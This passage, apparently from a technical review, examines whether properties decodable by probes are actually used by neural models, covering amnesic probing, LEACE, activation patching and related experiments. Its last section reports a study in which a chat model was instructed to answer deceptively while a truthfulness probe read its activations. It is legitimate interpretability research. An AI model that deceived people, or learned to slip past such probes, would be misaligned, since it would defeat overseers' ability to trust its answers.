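Pimentel and colleagues' own experiments show the difference too. They argued that researchers should use the most accurate probe available, because it gives the closest estimate of the mutual information. With the best probes they could train, BERT did better than fastText in only five of eleven languages, even though in theory BERT's vectors contain at least as much information about a word's part of speech as fastText's, which ignore context. They attribute this to the difficulty of learning the right function from limited data, and conclude that the field needs a definition of *ease of extraction*. A year later, in *A Bayesian Framework for Information-Theoretic Probing*, Pimentel and Cotterell (2021) called the equality between sentence and representation "rather unintuitive" and proposed a measure that accounts for limited data and background knowledge.

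### Why simple properties stay easy to extract

Even if the BiLSTMs are one-to-one, that would not explain why a small probe detects c with 90% accuracy, because a one-to-one encoder could still scramble c as thoroughly as a cipher does. A better explanation is that simple properties of the input are easy to extract before training starts, and training only partly removes them.

Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, tested this with image classifiers. Each image showed a shape with a texture and a colour. They trained each network to classify one of these three features while the other two varied independently of the label, then trained linear probes for all three. In untrained networks, every feature was already decodable above chance, and colour was perfectly decodable from some layers. Training made the relevant feature easier to decode and the irrelevant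 ones harder, though these generally remained decodable above chance.

So training suppresses some unused information, which fits the drop in the BiLSTMs' tense and number scores after NLI training. It can even suppress useful information. When shape and colour both predicted the label perfectly, one of the image networks mostly represented colour, and shape became harder to decode from some layers than before training.

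How well a probe can decode an unused property seems to depend on how simple the property is. Hermann and Lampinen also trained small networks on strings of 32 ones and zeros. Half of each string contained an easy feature, which a linear classifier can compute, and the other half contained a hard one, which requires combining several digits. Probes decoded the easy feature fairly well even when it was useless for predicting the label, but they decoded the hard feature reliably only when the network was using it. Probes could still decode individual digits with around 80% accuracy when the feature those digits belonged to was useless.

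*Learned feature representations are biased by complexity, learning order, position, and more* (Lampinen, Chan and Hermann, 2024) reports a similar experiment, in which a linear probe could read an easy feature from an untrained network with at least 98% accuracy. The presence of a c is closer to that easy feature than to a hard one, so it is probably fairly easy to detect in the letter task's BiLSTMs before training too, though nobody has run this check on them.

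If this pattern holds more widely, a high probe score is better evidence of use when the property is hard to compute and an untrained network scores poorly on it. Tense in an NLI encoder is not such a property, because untrained encoders with pretrained embeddings already score well on it.

A property's weak representation, on the other hand, is poor evidence that a network does *not* use it. In *Representation biases*, Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2025) describe a network that learned to report both an easy and a hard feature perfectly. The easy feature accounted for over 50% of the variance in the network's last hidden layer and the hard one for only about 5%, although the output layer needed both.

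## Later experiments that remove or alter the decoded information

In their discussion, Ravichander and colleagues recommend methods that intervene in a model's representations and measure the effect on its predictions. *Amnesic Probing* (Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues, 2020) introduced such a method the same year. Unlike adversarial training, the method removes a property from the vectors of an already trained model.

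### Amnesic probing

The method begins with an ordinary linear probe. Suppose the probe predicts a property from the vector h by computing w·h, where w is a weight vector of length one. The researchers replace h with

h′ = h − (w·h)w,

which deletes the part of h that lies along w. Now w·h′ is zero for every input, so this probe can't tell inputs apart any more. Another probe might still succeed with a different direction, so they train a new one on the altered vectors, delete its direction as well, and repeat. They stop when a new probe scores within one point of always guessing the most common label. The procedure is called iterative nullspace projection (INLP). If the property has more than two values, each round deletes one direction per value.

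The altered vectors then go through the rest of the model. If the model's accuracy falls, it may have used the property, but deleting that many directions from the vectors could lower accuracy regardless of what they encode. Elazar and colleagues therefore also delete an equal number of random directions and compare the two drops in accuracy. As a second control, they attach the correct value of the property to each altered vector and retrain the output layer. If accuracy recovers, the loss of that property is enough to explain the drop.

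They applied this to the last layer of BERT, which is trained to fill in masked words. In the main experiment no words were masked, so BERT only had to reproduce a word it could see, which it did 94% of the time. The table gives accuracy in per cent.

| Property | Probe | Most common label | Directions removed | Word prediction after removal | After random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 76.0 | 11.4 | 738 | 7.1 | 12.3 |
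| Fine part of speech | 89.5 | 13.2 | 585 | 12.3 | 56.5 |
| Coarse part of speech | 92.3 | 31.8 | 264 | 61.9 | 89.7 |
| Named-entity type | 93.5 | 86.1 | 133 | 83.1 | 92.6 |
| Start of a phrase | 85.1 | 59.3 | 36 | 94.2 | 93.8 |
| End of a phrase | 83.1 | 58.5 | 22 | 94.3 | 93.9 |

Removing information about coarse part of speech (noun, verb, determiner and so on) cut BERT's word prediction accuracy from 94.1% to 61.9%, far more than random removal did. Removing information about where phrases start did not harm prediction, although a probe could detect phrase starts with 85% accuracy. Elazar and colleagues conclude that BERT uses part of speech at this stage but does not use phrase boundaries.

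After part-of-speech information was removed, BERT made the kind of errors one would expect. In a version of the experiment with masked words, accuracy fell from 82% to 17% on determiners, but only from 43% to 34% on nouns. In some sentences, BERT replaced "and" with "rotate" and "a" with "final".

The result for phrase boundaries is less certain. With masked words, removing phrase ends had a small effect, lowering accuracy from 57.7% to 56.2%, while random removal lowered it to 57.3%. Removing phrase boundaries from BERT's middle layers also did more harm than removing them from most other layers. BERT may therefore use phrase boundaries in earlier layers but use them little by the last layer.

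### A correlation over six properties

*Amnesic Probing* also reports that probe accuracy "does not correlate with task importance". The rank correlation across the six properties in the table is 8.5, presumably in hundredths, with a p-value of 0.871. With six data points, a rank correlation has to reach about 0.89 to be significant at the usual 5% level, so the test could have detected only a nearly perfect relationship.

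The result also depends on using raw accuracy. The probe for named entities has the highest accuracy, 93.5%, but always answering "not an entity" would get about 86%. If we rank the probes by how far their accuracy exceeds that of always guessing the most common label, the correlation with the drop in word prediction becomes 0.77. This is still not significant, and it would be weak evidence anyway, because the properties rank in exactly the same order by drop as by number of directions removed. Elazar and colleagues acknowledge that these differences make it hard to compare the importance of properties.

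So the six results do not show that probe accuracy is unrelated to use. They include a property that was easy to decode and whose removal did no harm, but it is unclear whether BERT was using it.

### When removal changes nothing

To check the method, one needs a task where the relevant properties are known. Rozanova, Valentino and colleagues (2023), in *Interventional Probing in High Dimensions*, used NLI pairs that differ in one noun phrase. "Some dogs are asleep" entails "Some animals are asleep", but "No dogs are asleep" does not entail "No animals are asleep". By construction, the answer depends on two things:

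- the *lexical relation* between the exchanged phrases, such as "animals" being more general than "dogs";
- the *context monotonicity*, which is upward if one can safely substitute a more general phrase, as after "some", and downward if one can safely substitute a more specific one, as after "no".

They ran amnesic probing on several BERT and RoBERTa models (RoBERTa is a variant of BERT). One RoBERTa model answered 79.79% of these pairs correctly, and probes could decode both properties from its final sentence vector.

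| Removed from the vector | Probe accuracy before | Probe accuracy after | Change in NLI accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Context monotonicity | 87.7% | 41.4% | −0.09 points |
| Lexical relation | 80.6% | 40.2% | +0.06 |
| Both together | 64.5% | 20.5% | +0.32 |
| The correct answer itself | 78.1% | 40.6% | −1.57 |

By the reasoning of *Amnesic Probing*, this model uses neither of the two properties that determine the answers. It could be using some other cue that happens to work, but that would not easily explain the last row, where the model still gave the correct answer 78% of the time after the researchers had "removed" it. The model computes its output from the altered vector, so that vector must still have contained the answer in a form that the final classifier could read but the new probes failed to find.

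In a second RoBERTa model, removing the answer did lower performance by 16.53 points, but removing both properties together lowered it by only 1.67. So the method can give quite different results for models of the same design.

Rozanova and colleagues suspect that the vectors store the information redundantly and that INLP removes too few directions when a property has only two or three values. They also tried the reverse, *mnestic* probing, which keeps only the directions that the probes selected and deletes the rest. As they kept more directions, NLI accuracy rose much faster with directions for the lexical relation or the answer than with random ones. For monotonicity, the advantage over random directions was not clear. In some draws, as few as three random directions were enough to restore the model's original accuracy, so a comparison with a single random draw can easily mislead.

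Phrase boundaries in BERT are also a two-valued property, and INLP removed only 22 or 36 of the vector's 768 dimensions. This removal also seems to have been incomplete. BERT still named 94% of the words correctly, and a word like "the" usually begins a phrase, so one could almost certainly guess phrase starts better than chance from BERT's output alone.

A null result therefore does not prove that a model ignores a property. *Verb Conjugation in Transformers Is Determined by Linear Encodings of Subject Number* (2023) presents strong evidence that BERT uses a linear encoding of the subject's number to choose a verb form, but notes that its INLP-based approach could never prove that BERT does *not* use such an encoding.

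### Removing less

INLP can also remove too much. To eliminate grammatical relations from BERT, Elazar and colleagues deleted 738 of 768 directions, leaving only 30. In *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE*, Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer (2025) repeated three of the six experiments with two methods that remove less.

*Mean projection* trains no probes. For each value of the property, it takes the average vector of the words with that value, subtracts the average vector of all other words, and deletes the resulting direction. It needs only one pass, so it deletes 12 directions for the 12 coarse parts of speech. *LEACE* also works in one pass and is proven to remove all linear information about the property from the data it is fitted to. The table gives word prediction accuracy after each removal, with the accuracy after removing equally many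 random directions in brackets. The original accuracy was 94.1%.

| Property | INLP | Mean projection | LEACE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grammatical relation | 8.7 (4.7) | 79.5 (94.0) | 86.8 (93.7) |
| Fine part of speech | 14.6 (4.9) | 65.4 (93.9) | 71.0 (94.0) |
| Coarse part of speech | 73.0 (90.2) | 86.9 (94.1) | 90.2 (94.0) |

With INLP, random removal did more damage than targeted removal for two of the three properties. For fine part of speech, this reverses the original finding. Dobrzeniecka and colleagues attribute the difference largely to random factors that affect how many rounds INLP needs. With mean projection and LEACE, targeted removal did more damage for all three properties, and random removal did almost none. Supplying the correct labels brought accuracy back to about 97% for every property.

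This is much better evidence that BERT uses all three properties, but it also suggests that *Amnesic Probing* overestimated how much they matter. Removing coarse part of speech causes a drop of 4 to 7 points here, compared with 32 in the original study, even though linear probes recover the property no better afterwards. Much of the original drop probably came from losing other information.

Dobrzeniecka and colleagues did not retest phrase boundaries, because the original data were unavailable and they expected to learn little. The clearest case of a decodable property that BERT seemed not to use therefore remains unchecked with the better methods. A gentler method, which removes fewer directions, reduces the risk of mistaking general damage to the model for use of the property. But if INLP failed to detect use because redundant information remained, removing fewer directions probably would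 not reveal it either.

### Changing a model's answers with a probe

Some interventions support the original inference from probing. Giulianelli and colleagues tested an LSTM language model on sentences such as "An official estimate issued in 2003 suggests…", where it had to prefer "suggests" to "suggest". They trained probes to predict from its hidden states whether the verb should be singular or plural. The probe on the upper layer's memory cells was right 91% of the time when the model chose the correct verb form, but only 65% when it chose the wrong one.

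They then used the probes to change the hidden states. After the model had processed the subject, they computed the probe's error relative to the correct grammatical number. They shifted the hidden state and memory cell slightly in the direction that reduced this error (the negative gradient) and let the model continue. Its accuracy rose from 78.1% to 85.4% on ordinary sentences and from 70.7% to 75.6% on nonsense sentences with the same grammar.

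The first increase amounts to only three more correct answers out of 41 ordinary sentences. The increase on the 369 nonsense sentences, about 18 more correct answers, is firmer evidence. The paper reports no comparison with a random shift of the same size, but there is no obvious reason why a random shift would favour the correct verb form. The probe had evidently found information that the model used.

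Similar evidence exists for BERT. *Counterfactual Interventions Reveal the Causal Effect of Relative Clause Representations* (2021) altered the information in BERT's word vectors about where relative clauses begin and end, and BERT's choice of verb number changed in the way English grammar predicts. *Probing for the Usage of Grammatical Number* (2022) found that in every layer, linear probes could recover nearly all information about grammatical number from BERT's vectors for nouns and verbs, but telling which encodings BERT used still required interventions.

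In *The Functional Relevance of Probed Information*, Hanna, Zamparelli and Mareček (2023) intervened on the vectors of individual words in BERT. Probes could find the subject's number in the vector of every word in a sentence, but BERT used this information only from the vectors of the subject and the words that agree with it.

In these successful cases, the task requires the property, since nobody can choose between "suggests" and "suggest" without knowing the subject's number. Even before training a probe, the researcher therefore has a reason to expect the model to use the property. There was no such reason to expect models to use tense for MultiNLI.

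### Predicting what a model will learn to use

Probing can also help predict what a model will do after further training. Lovering, Jha and colleagues (2021), in *Predicting Inductive Biases of Pre-Trained Models*, fine-tuned language models to tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones. In each dataset, a reliable feature always gave the right answer and a shortcut usually did. For example, the reliable feature might be that the verb agrees with its subject, and the shortcut that the noun just before the verb is singular. "The piano teachers of the lawyer wounds the handyman" has the shortcut but is ungrammatical. The researchers varied the share of such counterexamples in the training data from zero to half.

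They measured how easy each feature was to extract by its *minimum description length*, the number of bits needed to transmit the feature's labels to someone who already has the inputs and trains a classifier on them as the labels arrive. The faster the classifier learns, the fewer bits are needed. The easier the reliable feature was to extract compared with the shortcut, the fewer counterexamples a model needed before it got nearly everything right. Across 20 datasets, the rank correlation between these two quantities was −0.82 for BERT and −0.67 for T5, another pretrained model. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-tuning of Language Models is Biased Towards More Extractable Features* reports the same kind of preference for easily extracted features when fine-tuning uses reinforcement learning.

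This is evidence that what one can extract from a model is related to what it uses, but it does not justify inferring use from a single probe score. The predictor compares two features, and in most cases it did better than the extractability of either feature alone. Lovering and colleagues also updated the whole model while measuring extractability, whereas a probe is trained on frozen vectors. They predicted what a model would use after more training, not what it already uses. They add that they have not shown the relationship to be causal.

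Their result does fit the use that Ravichander and colleagues see for probes. When someone builds another system on one model's sentence vectors, a probe can show what information is available to that system, regardless of whether the first model used the information or how it got there. A high tense score for a controlled model would suggest that someone could build a tense detector on its vectors.

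### Counting objects in images

Two recent studies compare decoding and causal effect within the same model. Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, studied a 12-layer vision transformer that counts black shapes on a grid. The model divides an image into patches and computes a vector for each patch at every layer. An additional vector, CLS, collects information from the patches, and the final classifier uses it to predict the count.

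The researchers used *activation patching*, which means copying a vector from the model's run on one image into its run on another. In one test, the first image had two objects, A and B, and the second had only A. They copied the vector for A from the first run into the second. In the middle layers, this changed the model's answer from 1 to 2. Object A is in both images, so its vector from the first run must have carried some information about the rest of that image.

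Huang and Chang also trained linear probes to read the total count from single vectors, and the two methods disagreed in both directions:

| Vector | Layers | Can a probe read the count? | Does patching change the answer? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Object patch | Middle | Poorly | Yes |
| Object patch | Final | Over 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Middle | About 90% accuracy | No |
| CLS | Final | Over 90% accuracy | Yes |

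They found the same patching pattern in 20 pairs of images. The second row is the clearest example of information that is decodable but unused. The architecture partly explains this, because once the last layer has updated CLS, information in the object patches can no longer reach the classifier.

The other two mismatches are harder to interpret. In the middle layers, later attention steps may overwrite the patched CLS vector with information from the object patches. The count in CLS could then be one of several redundant copies, and replacing one copy would not change the answer. For the object patches that affect the answer but yield a poor probe score, a larger training set might have made the count easier to decode, since the 1,000-image dataset left only 750 vectors to train a probe on 768 dimensions. Even so, anyone who looked for the important vectors by probe accuracy alone would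 have picked the wrong ones in the middle layers.

### What a truthfulness probe reads

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) examined a probe for truthfulness in Gemma-2-9B-Instruct, a chat model from 2024. They gave the model factual statements and told it to answer "True" or "False" deceptively. The probe used the model's activations at layer 20 and separated true from false statements almost perfectly (an AUROC of 0.98, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect).

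To see what the probe was detecting, they used a *sparse autoencoder*, a network that approximates each activation vector as a sum of a few of 16,384 "features", each with its own direction. They ranked the features in two ways: by how closely their directions match the probe's, and by how strongly a small change in the feature would affect the model's preference for "True" over "False". Twelve features were in the top 100 of both rankings, where chance would give fewer than one.

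They then deleted sets of 16 features, counted how often the model's answer changed, and measured the relative change in the probe's output.

| Deleted features | Answers changed | Shift in the probe's reading |
|---|---|---|
| Largest contribution to the probe's reading | 17.6% | 0.40 |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% | 0.05 |
| Closest to the probe's direction | 6.1% | 0.16 |
| Strongest estimated effect on the answer | 5.4% | 0.06 |
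| Random | 0.8% | 0.00 |

The features closest to the probe's direction moved the probe's reading three times as much as the features high in both rankings, but changed only half as many answers. The probe's weights therefore don't show which features drive the answers.

The first row, however, makes the paper's title seem too strong. A feature can point in the probe's direction but contribute little to the probe's reading because it is rarely active. Tiwari and colleagues therefore also selected features by their actual contribution, which takes activity into account. Deleting these features moved the probe's reading the most and changed the most answers. Deleting the probe's entire direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the model uses something the probe detected, although most answers stayed the same.
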